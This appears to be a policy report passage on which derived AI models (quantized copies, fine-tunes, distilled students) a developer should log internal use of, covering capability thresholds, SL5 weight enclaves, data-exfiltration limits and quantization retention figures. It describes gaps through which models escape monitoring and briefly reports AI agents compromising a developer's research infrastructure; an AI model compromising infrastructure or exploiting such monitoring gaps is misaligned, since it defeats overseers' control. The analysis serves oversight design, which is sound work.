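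The share would also have to count contributions from all covered models together, so that five models supplying 1% each reach the minimum. IAEA safeguards use a similar precaution. A state can ask to exempt small quantities of nuclear material, but the limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is one kilogram in total across the state. If the state processes or stores exempt material with safeguarded material, the agreement must provide for reapplying safeguards to the exempt material.

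A minimum share would not exempt quantized copies or most fine-tuned models, because nearly everything in them comes from the parent. For those, and for distilled models that exceed the minimum, the developer would need a test that could release a model from the duty. The duty would apply from the start and end only when someone showed that the model lacked the abilities that made its parent worth covering. The developer would have to pay for testing harmless models or keep logging them.

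The test would also require deciding how much ability is enough to matter, which can't be determined from a model's descent. It would apply only to models with a covered ancestor. An equally capable model that the developer trained from scratch, without using any covered model, would need no release from the duty because the duty would never have applied to it.

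## Third view: the duty depends on what the model can do

Under a capability rule, a developer must log staff use of any model that can do certain dangerous things, wherever the model came from. An insider who wants help seizing power can get as much from a model trained from scratch as from an equally capable derivative of a listed model.

This view handles some cases more sensibly than a rule based on descent. A tiny student model that only sorts customers' emails needs no log, and nobody has to formally exempt it. If the developer trained a slightly smaller model from scratch alongside its best one, the duty applies to both as long as both are capable enough. When a covered model supplied 1% of another model's training text, nobody has to decide whether that is enough to extend the duty.

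The rule also applies to derivatives that become more capable than their parent models. Suppose a team takes a model below the threshold and trains it further until it is far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. An inheritance rule would not cover the new model because it has no covered ancestor. Under a capability rule, the duty starts when the model crosses the threshold. The same is true of a model that the company downloaded or licensed, even if nobody there knows its ancestry.

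### A draft security standard and a reporting guide

This view already appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, version 0.1), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers. It defines covered models as "frontier AI models passing capability thresholds designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection", where SL5 means Security Level 5 and the organisation is the developer. The draft uses this definition for models that need protection from theft and sabotage, so applying it to usage logs is an extension.

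Under this definition, a derivative is covered only if it passes a threshold itself. The draft protects a covered model's outputs because someone could use them to distil the model, but a model trained on those outputs doesn't automatically become covered. Covered models run in isolated parts of the network, and "lower-risk models" can run outside them. To limit the data leaving the isolated area, the draft suggests that covered models could write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. Some of those less capable models could well be distilled from the covered model.

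The definition also affects how closely a developer watches its staff. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels based on access to covered models and critical infrastructure, and vetting and monitoring become stricter with each level. If a developer leaves a strong derivative off its list, staff who use it may face lighter checks, and their use may not be logged.

The IAPS guide on internal risk reports takes a similar approach. Delaney and colleagues say that reporting can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released to the public, which could happen for three reasons:

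- It is more capable. This includes an existing model that becomes substantially better at acting as an agent after further training on new practice tasks.
- It has fewer safeguards, as a helpful-only version does.
- Its developer trained it in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, for example so that it reasons in vectors instead of human language.

Adding one tool or editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) does not by itself bring a system into scope. If the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased since the last report, the developer of a system in scope has to update its safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe). The guide allows 14 days for this. It also recommends a report every three months, partly because many small changes can add up to a large one.

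The guide doesn't discuss quantized copies, but its test can be applied to the researcher's 4-bit copy. Suppose the parent is stronger than any model the developer has released, and the developer has already reported on it. The copy is in scope if it too is stronger than the released models. It gives an insider no more means than the parent does. But if the researcher's test machine keeps no log, the opportunity for misuse has increased, and on a strict reading the developer must send the regulator an update.

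A logging rule could borrow this test of scope, but it would have to apply to every model in scope, not only the riskiest. Like the guide, it should also take missing safeguards into account. If the developer measured ability only on a version that refuses dangerous requests, a helpful-only copy of the same model could appear to fall below the threshold.

Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models. Under a capability rule, the duty would continue for these models, because retirement doesn't change what a model can do. A rule that listed models by name might stop covering them once they were no longer in regular use.

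### Models, families and variants in company policies

Most large developers already use capability thresholds for other purposes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let developers choose the levels.

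The thresholds apply to any model or system that has the relevant ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) describes "AI systems" that can do particular things, such as replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for "covered systems" that cross a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels for frontier AI models. Under this wording, a 4-bit copy that keeps the relevant ability is over the threshold, like its parent.

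However, developers often assess models in groups. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, and to justify each grouping. It includes an internal model only after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from serious misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A 4-bit copy would rarely pose significantly greater risks than its parent, so it would rarely get its own analysis.

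OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, provides for an updated report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. It does not consider an update necessary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

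The threshold applies to each model, but the evidence may come from a family of models. The developer considers a variant separately only if it thinks the variant differs materially. This is reasonable for risk reports, where repeating the same analysis for near-identical copies would be wasteful. A logging rule could accept the same groupings if the duty applied to every model in a covered group. The developer would then test one strong member of the group and log the use of all of them.

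The existing thresholds may also measure the wrong abilities. The threats in METR's comparison include weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, manipulation and loss of control, but no company has a separate category for a seizure of power by the people who run the models. A model could excel at strategic planning yet fall below every threshold for biology or hacking. Anthropic's current policy comes closest to addressing Forethought's concern. Its threshold for automated research refers to rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. At that level, it recommends that developers across the industry show that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive. Their argument also has to account for unauthorised modification of models.

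A threshold also needs a baseline to compare the model with. One of OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. As the technology improves, more models will cross a threshold with a fixed baseline like this, and the log will eventually include models that give insiders no special advantage. The IAPS test instead compares internal systems with the developer's current public ones. Once the developer released the parent model, an ordinary 4-bit copy would normally drop out of scope, while a helpful-only copy would stay in. This moving baseline is better for addressing exclusive access, because it compares what insiders can use with what is available to everyone else.

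### Who decides that a model is covered

In all these schemes, someone at the developer decides which models are above the threshold. Under the SL5 draft, the organisation designates its own thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google DeepMind's policy, concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

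This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent secret use by a small group, because that group may include the people who decide what the log covers. Even an honest developer has a reason to keep the list short if the same list triggers SL5's isolated networks and two-person approvals, which are expensive. Logging costs much less, so it could have its own list with a lower threshold.

One option is to let an outside body decide. Anthropic writes that third parties would probably be best placed to determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. It has committed to having some Risk Reports reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest in the company, but this review is mandatory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated-research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit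 Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can request a review in other cases. Without such a request, outside review is required only after Anthropic has decided that the model crosses the threshold, which is the decision that matters most here.

For a logging duty, the outside body could set the threshold and control exemptions, leaving routine testing to the developer. The developer could add a model to the list of logged models at any time but would need the body's consent to remove one, much as the IAEA decides when nuclear safeguards end. The developer would also have to give the body an inventory of all its models, including those the developer considered too weak to log.

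Without an outside body, a developer could at least require two approvals to remove a model from the list, as with exemptions from an inheritance rule. The SL5 draft recommends dual authorisation for sensitive operations on covered models, with at least one specially vetted custodian among the approvers for operations on weights. Under the draft's definition, a model that leaves the list is no longer covered, so removing it deserves the same care as those operations. Requiring two approvals would stop one researcher from acting alone, but would do less to stop a chief executive whom both approvers report to.

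### Before anyone has tested the model

Finding out what a model can do takes longer than checking its hash or looking up its parent. Delaney and colleagues recommend controlled trials of whether a model helps people develop weapons, but only after significant advances in capability, because the trials take so long. The researcher may make, run and delete her 4-bit copy within a day. If the duty began only when a test result arrived, it would never apply to her copy.

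A developer could instead treat every model as covered until a test shows that it is below the threshold. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has taken a similar approach to safeguards, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A developer that did the same for logging would record use of the 4-bit copy from its first run. If the copy later turned out to be too weak to matter, the developer would have stored some unnecessary records, which is much less serious than having no records for a dangerous model.

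It is hard to decide which models a capability rule should cover before they are tested. Developers also make spam filters and toy models for finding bugs, which no one wants to test for weapons capabilities. To exempt these without testing, the rule has to use something known beforehand, such as the model's parent, its size, the computing power used to train it or the machine it runs on. None of these measures ability directly, so a capability rule has to be combined with another kind of rule that determines which models it initially covers. For derivatives, descent is a natural choice, because the parent's test results are the best available guide to what an untested copy can do. Descent can't be used for a model trained from scratch, because it has no parent.

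Test results also go out of date. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 on some test, and an internal model scores 50. If its developer fine-tunes it every day and each round adds half a point, the model reaches 60 after 20 days, although no single round made a material difference. If the next test is due three months after the first, staff could use the model above the threshold for about ten weeks without a log. Comparing each version with the last one tested, rather than with the previous day's, would help. So would retesting once the accumulated training passes a set amount.

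A model can become more useful even if its weights stay the same, because people find better prompts and tools for it. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A logging rule could also include a safety margin. With a margin of ten points, the rule would have covered the model in the example from the day it scored 50.

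## Fourth view: the duty covers all use on the developer's systems

Under a system-wide rule, a developer must log every run of every AI model on its machines. The researcher with the 4-bit copy has to log her tests because she runs them on a company computer. Nobody needs to compare hashes, trace the copy's parent or wait for test results.

This rule settles many cases that are hard under the others. The developer logs every model from its first run, including merged models, students trained on a covered model's worked solutions, smaller models trained from scratch and downloaded models. If daily fine-tuning slowly makes a weak model dangerous, the developer already has the records, whichever day the model crossed the threshold. Because there is no list of covered models, an executive also can't avoid logging a model by keeping it off the list.

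Because this view covers every model, staff can't argue that a copy is exempt. But a test machine without recording software still produces no log entries, and an entry may still give only the name of an experiment, not the model. The missing model name matters less under this view, because a reviewer can search the log by employee or content. If the log also stored the hash of each loaded file, the reviewer could identify the model by looking up its hash in a register of approved hashes.

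### Adler's proposal and the word "frontier"

Steven Adler made a similar proposal in April 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he asks companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. As models improve, he expects companies to need real-time controls that can also intervene in the most urgent interactions.

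Adler worries mainly about misbehaving AI rather than human insiders. Companies use unreleased models to write security code and analyse safety tests, so a model could weaken the software meant to contain it. The same log would also help detect an employee misusing a model.

However, the proposal applies to "frontier models", which leaves open whether derivatives are covered. A 4-bit copy of a frontier model may or may not count as one, and a much smaller distilled model is even harder to classify. California's SB 53 uses the same term in its duties on internal use. A logging rule could avoid this problem by requiring any company with a frontier model to log the use of all its models.

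It is hard to tell how close companies are to doing this, because no developer appears to have published the share of its internal use that it monitors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company expanded its monitoring after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, but gives no percentage. The paper's statistics on coding agents cover "most, but not all, usage" because the tools change quickly. OpenAI compiled these statistics to study research productivity, and its security logs may be more complete.

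Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the risk of misalignment in agents the companies use internally. Checking that a log includes every model in use would be a different exercise and would require a full inventory of those models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

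In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should mainly apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers companies that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. They don't propose usage logs or take a position on which duties these companies should have.

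Part of their argument is that a rule for each new model has to define "new", because developers often make models by fine-tuning or combining existing ones. If every small change counts, the company has to file reports constantly. Limiting the rule to important changes requires criteria for importance, and it is still unclear which technical changes create serious risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the duty on the company and let it decide how to draw the boundaries between its models. Their example is model specs, which describe how a model should behave. Every model a company offers to the public would need an up-to-date spec, but the company could write one for all its models or a separate one for each. Usage logs could work the same way. The company would have to log use of the 4-bit copy whether it called the copy a new model or a version of the old one.

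They also point out that several models together can create a risk that none creates alone. In one of their examples, a company's best agent lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, but a much weaker model has it. A log of the agent's use would cover only part of what someone did with the two models. Similarly, a system may run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which meets a threshold.

They also argue that capability rules give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers new duties. Under system-wide logging, a worrying test result doesn't add to the logging duty, because the developer already logs the model's use.

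A spending threshold determines which companies have duties, but not what they must log. A law could apply to every company that spends over $1 billion and still require logs only for "frontier models". Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design that would suit logging better. A company that has trained at least one model above a set level of computing power or training cost would take on duties for all its activities. A logging duty would then cover every model the company runs.

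One objection is that a company could split itself into smaller firms to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to handle this, such as banking rules on companies under common control, and that such attempts would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Common-control rules would matter for a logging duty if a sister company ran the derivative.

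They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies below the threshold. This is less of a problem for a duty meant to prevent exclusive use, because insiders gain less of an advantage from an ability that many companies have. But a small independent company that licensed a strong derivative from a frontier developer would have no duty to log its use.

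### Where the developer's systems end

In a system-wide rule, "the developer's systems" is difficult to define because developers rent computers from cloud companies, hire contractors and share models with partners. The definition should therefore include machines the developer rents or controls as well as those it owns, and workstations as well as data centres.

The rule also has to define use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) describes internal deployment as a developer making a model or system available for use within the company. On a narrow reading, the researcher has not made her copy available to anyone, so a rule that covers deployed models might not apply to it, while a rule that covers running a model would.

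Research exemptions could cause a similar problem. Pistillo explains that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, partly because the act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A logging rule with such an exemption could leave out most experimental copies, even if it covered every machine.

A purely system-wide rule does not apply to a copy of the weights on a machine outside the definition of the developer's systems. Requiring a log there would take a rule based on descent or capability. System-wide logging therefore depends on the weights staying on machines that keep the log.

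### How weight enclaves would treat derivatives

The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, gives a detailed plan for this kind of custody. It describes a network with no connection to outside networks. The network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights. These include systems for training, fine-tuning and running the model, and for studying its internal workings.

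Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave. Staff can't use interactive coding environments, in which a programmer types commands and sees the results immediately, inside the enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Two people must approve sensitive operations on covered models.

Enclaves would also make it easier to keep a complete usage log. Staff outside an enclave reach its models through a controlled interface, where the developer could record every request. Inside the enclave, the developer could sign only programs that record every model run, whether the model is the parent or a derivative.

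The draft's controls differ in how far they apply to a derivative that the developer has not designated as covered:

| Control | What it applies to | Effect on the undesignated derivative |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | The whole SL5 network | Applies anywhere on the network |
| Signed code only, no interactive coding | Weight enclaves | Applies only while the derivative is in an enclave |
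| Limited outbound data | The boundary of each enclave | Applies only to data leaving an enclave, and protects small models less |
| Approval by two people | Operations that the developer chooses, especially on covered models and their encryption keys | May apply to making the derivative, but not necessarily to using it |

Staff would have to quantize or fine-tune a covered model in an enclave, using signed software, but the draft doesn't clearly require the resulting model to stay there. The developer could class it as lower-risk and run it outside the enclave.

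A distilled student may never be in an enclave, because training it requires only the covered model's outputs, some of which leave the enclave during normal work. In the wider SL5 network, AI-written experiments can run in confined environments without full human review of their code. Signed code therefore can't guarantee a complete log there, and the confined environments would have to record which models they run. Alternatively, the developer could apply the duty to every derivative by default, as under an inheritance rule.

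Some of these controls are already in use. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it described two-party authorisation for access to weights, lists of approved software and preliminary limits on the data leaving environments that hold weights.

### Limits that depend on the size of the weights

Limits on outbound data protect a large model because its weights would take a long time to transfer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if covered models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Small derivatives may not meet this condition, in which case the developer needs other controls.

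The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bits per weight, divided by eight. If a security team wanted any covered model to take at least 200 days to leave an enclave, it would need to limit how much data could leave each day. The table gives that daily limit for a parent with 1 trillion weights, a 4-bit copy of it and a much smaller student.

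| Model | Number of weights | Bits per weight | Size | Daily limit for 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 10 GB |
| Quantized copy | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Quantized student | 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 75 MB |

If the team set the limit for the parent alone, the copy would have a quarter of the intended protection and the student less than 1%. The team therefore has to set the limit for the smallest covered derivative in the enclave. The same applies to any control that relies on the parent's size, including an alarm that responds only to very large transfers.

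A limit of 75 MB a day would interfere with ordinary work. At about four bytes of text per token, it allows 19 million tokens to leave each day. Shared among 1,000 researchers, that is 19,000 tokens each, or roughly one long report. The draft leaves the exact limits open but suggests ways to send less data, such as removing the model's reasoning from its responses and combining results inside the enclave.

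The developer could also keep small derivatives in a separate enclave with a lower limit, so that work on the parent could continue under the higher one. Encryption and two-person approval protect a small file just as well as a large one. A student that keeps enough of the parent's ability to be covered would need these controls, because its small size gives it little protection.

### The cost of logging everything

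A frontier developer could easily store a complete log, even though it would contain an enormous amount of text. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, $600 buys 60 million tokens, or about 240 MB of text. For 1,000 researchers, that comes to around 88 TB a year.

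Reviewing the text is much harder. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read one researcher's tokens from one day. Much of the text would be repeated, since agents often reread the same files and instructions, but software would still have to do most of the reviewing. People could then examine what it flagged, along with a random selection of the rest.

Taken literally, a duty to log every run would also cover training and automated tests, in which a model may answer millions of practice questions. A reviewer rarely needs every answer, so for these jobs the log could record who started the job, which model and code it used, what the task was and how much computing time it took, along with a sample of the outputs. The developer could then compare the computing time in the log with the total time its processors were busy. A large gap would suggest that some use was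 missing from the log.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how controls affect research. After discovering the compromise on July 20, it temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used, then restored it with significant restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted. During this period OpenAI also paused such training for two weeks for models intended for release, so the fall doesn't reflect the restrictions alone.

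On August 7, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on one new model, Astra, which then had to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power in those workloads before August 7.

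OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models. It doesn't say whether any were derivatives of Astra, and the figures cover only one week at one company. Logging is also less of a burden than moving work to a more secure environment, so it would probably have a smaller effect. Even so, the episode supports a system-wide rule. If logging applies to only one model and slows work on it, researchers may use other models to save time, not to avoid being logged, and more of their work will go unrecorded. Applying the same logging to every model would remove that reason to switch.

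Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than storage. The Next Web, citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that nearly 98% of the company's employees use its coding agent, Codex, and that use has grown rapidly in groups including the legal team. A complete log at such a company would include legal advice, personnel matters, unfixed security flaws and research secrets. It would also collect the outputs of the company's best models in one place, making it a valuable target for anyone who wanted to distil those models.

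Privacy law may limit what the developer can record about its staff. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring employees is feasible in California and Illinois. An executive with sole access to the log could also use it to watch critics inside the company, which would worsen the problem logging is meant to reduce. To prevent this, the developer could encrypt the logged text, require two people to approve opening it, and record every time someone reads it. An independent lawyer could review the legal team's entries.

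### Lighter records for small models

The developer could reduce these burdens by keeping full text only for its stronger models. For weaker ones, the log would record who ran the model, when and on which machine, the hash of the model's weights, and how much text went in and out. If each entry took 500 bytes, a million runs would take up only 0.5 GB. The entries would contain no confidential conversations but would still record what employees did.

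Two levels of logging require a way to decide which models belong in each. Size alone is a poor guide, because a well-trained student model with 30 billion weights may be more useful to an insider than a badly trained model ten times larger. A safer rule would require full logging for every model until a test shows that it is weak enough for lighter logging.

A wrong decision would do less damage under this rule than under one that exempts some models completely. If the developer mistakenly kept only light records for the 4-bit copy, an auditor could still find that the researcher had run an unfamiliar file for 40 hours in one week. The auditor could ask her about it and, if the file still existed, test it, although most of her prompts would be lost.

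The developer could recover some of that information by storing the full text of a random sample of runs. If it kept one run in 100, it would have an over 99% chance of storing at least one of 500 runs, but only about a 40% chance of storing at least one of 50. A sample would therefore be reasonably good at revealing sustained misuse of a small model, but could easily miss a short episode.

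## How much capability quantized, fine-tuned and distilled models keep

How much of the original model's capability a derivative keeps determines whether it stays above a capability threshold, and whether a developer can safely exempt it from logging or keep lighter records of its use.

Capability retention is the derivative's score on a test divided by the parent's. If the parent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the derivative answers 76, retention is 95%. Retention varies with the test. One compressed model described below kept 93% of its parent's score on a set of reasoning tests but only 60% on a test of tool use. Most published measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can alter and test, so applying the results to a developer's unreleased models takes some extrapolation.

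### How quantization rounds the weights

Developers usually train and store weights as 16-bit numbers. To quantize them, software divides the range of values into equal steps and replaces each weight with the nearest step. The size of a step is called the scale factor, s. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, calculate it from the largest and smallest values in a group of weights, where b is the number of bits:

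s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, write the rounding as

q = clip(round(x / s) + z)

x̂ = s × (q − z)

Here x is the original weight, q is the whole number the file stores, and x̂ is the value the model uses when it runs. The whole number z represents zero, and "clip" keeps q between 0 and 15 at 4 bits and between 0 and 7 at 3 bits.

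For example, a group of four weights (−0.42, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.63) has a range of 1.05, so the scale factor is 1.05 / 15 = 0.07 at 4 bits and 1.05 / 7 = 0.15 at 3 bits. The value of z is 6 at 4 bits and 3 at 3 bits.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Value used | Stored at 3 bits | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.30 |
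| 0.63 | 15 | 0.63 | 7 | 0.60 |

The largest error is 0.03 at 4 bits and 0.05 at 3 bits. At 8 bits the steps would be about 0.004 apart, so no error could exceed about 0.002. Each bit removed roughly doubles the distance between steps, so the damage grows quickly below 4 bits.

A single very large weight stretches the range and makes the steps coarser for every other weight in its group, so each small block of weights has its own scale factor, which takes some extra storage. As *QATFactory* (2026) explains, the MXFP4 format shares one 8-bit scale factor among 32 weights and so takes 4.25 bits per weight, while NVFP4 shares one among 16 and takes 4.5.

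Rounding to the nearest step is the simplest method, but two others are more common. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer, rounding the weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. AWQ gives extra protection to the weights that affect the output most. Both require running some sample text through the model, but no training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) used 256 samples of up to 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 262,000 tokens, which takes negligible work compared with training the parent.

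### Retention at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its capability too little to matter. Liu and colleagues quantized a family of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. With the best 8-bit method, every model's average score stayed within one point of the original, even though the method also rounded the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs.

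The table shows retention, as percentages, for models with only their weights rounded to lower precision. The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used AWQ, and the others from Lian and colleagues, who used GPTQ. The reasoning tests include competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The tool-use test requires the model to call software tools over several turns of a conversation.

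| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32 billion weights, five reasoning tests | 74.5 | 73.7 (99%) | 71.3 (96%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 14 billion, five reasoning tests | 71.9 | 69.9 (97%) | 66.6 (93%) |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, six reasoning tests | 74.8 | 74.6 (100%) | 74.7 (100%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, six reasoning tests | 72.5 | 71.6 (99%) | 67.1 (93%) |
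| Qwen3, 30 billion, tool use | 55.9 | 54.1 (97%) | 47.3 (85%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, tool use | 52.1 | 50.9 (98%) | 31.4 (60%) |

Based on the 4-bit column, the researcher's 4-bit copy of a covered model probably keeps nearly all of the parent's ability on tests like these. If the parent is well above a capability threshold, the copy will be too. A loss of two or three per cent could put the copy below the threshold only if the parent is barely above it.

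The small differences in the table are not reliable. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions for each of most of their reasoning tests, so one question changes a test score by a full point, and some compressed models scored higher than the originals. But the fall at 3 bits on the tool-use test is too large to dismiss as noise. The larger Qwen3 model's average on the reasoning tests showed no sign of this fall.

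The choice of quantization method also matters a great deal at 3 bits. The smaller Qwen3 model averaged 67.1 on the reasoning tests after GPTQ but only 45.7 after AWQ. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar gap on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, where one model's score fell from 85.6% to 71.6% with GPTQ and to 47.0% with AWQ. A register entry that gives only the number of bits would therefore be a poor guide to what a 3-bit copy can do.

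Quantization lowers a model's scores more on harder questions. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the intermediate numbers of their 32-billion-weight model to 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, 1.4 points on MATH-500, and nothing on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Testing a quantized copy only on easy questions can therefore miss the loss.

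How the parent model was trained may also affect how much capability survives rounding. Liu and colleagues compared two 32-billion-weight models at 3 bits. QwQ, which relied on reinforcement learning, lost 15.0 points on AIME, while a model distilled from a stronger one lost 10.0. They suggest that reinforcement learning produces more specialised skills, which rounding disturbs more easily, but they did not test this explanation. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily, so their models could lose more capability than the distilled ones in the table. However, frontier models are also large, and large models generally tolerate rounding better than small ones.

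Compressed models can also write more reasoning text before they answer. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ made the smaller Qwen3 model write 12% more on average across the six reasoning tests, while HQQ, a different method, made it write almost four times as much at 3 bits. Liu and colleagues saw no lengthening in models whose accuracy had barely fallen, so 4-bit compression does not always have this effect. Longer reasoning matters for the tool-use results above because Lian and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning per step, and a model that needs more text to reach the same conclusion may do worse under such a limit.

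### Long inputs

Losses are larger when a model has to work with a long document. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In some tests, they hid a fact in a passage of 64,000 or 128,000 tokens and asked the model to find it. In another, they gave the model whole books and asked whether statements about them were true. They also included two writing tasks.

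Both 8-bit methods lowered the average score across all tasks by less than one point. The three 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 points (GPTQ) and 6.9 points (BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit method in some widely used software). The losses grew with passage length and were larger in languages other than English. At 128,000 tokens, the average loss from 4-bit compression reached 23 points in the worst case.

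The averages mask large differences between models. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on the test of finding facts hidden in passages in 26 languages, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 points. The small losses on the questions about books are also misleading, because the original models scored only about 30%, when guessing would give 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), similarly found that rounding weights to 3 bits reduced performance more on texts above 4,000 tokens than on shorter ones. An AI agent's input can now be many times that length, because it can include files and the record of the agent's own work.

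A developer should not rely on these losses to keep a 4-bit copy harmless. AWQ avoided most of them on average, and anyone who wants a good copy can try several quantization methods and keep the best result. The results instead support testing copies on long inputs before concluding that they are weak.

### Models that developers release at 4 bits

Developers can avoid much of the damage from quantization by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. This is called quantization-aware training. OpenAI used it for the two open-weight models described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Over 90% of their weights are stored in the MXFP4 format, which uses 4.25 bits per weight.

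Several Chinese developers have done the same with much larger models. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit weights in most of the model and reported every benchmark result at that precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with 4-bit "expert" weights, which are used only for some tokens and take up most of the memory. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3 used 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. It scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

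For such a model, the 4-bit file may itself be the covered checkpoint, and a rule that treated low precision as a sign of low capability would exempt some of the strongest open-weight models. It is also less clear what a retention figure compares. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* reports that a converted version of Kimi K3 kept 99.52% of the original's score, but Kimi K3 already used 4-bit weights, so this figure does not measure the loss from 16 bits to 4. The only test was GSM8K, on which the original scored 96.82%, and a model can do well on primary-school arithmetic after losing much of its ability elsewhere.

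### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. It replaces each original matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW contains as many numbers as W.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. Their product supplies the change:

W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has 67,108,864 weights. In a LoRA of rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. In a model with 320 such matrices, LoRA would train 84 million weights and full fine-tuning would train 21.5 billion. The adapter file contains only B and A for each matrix.

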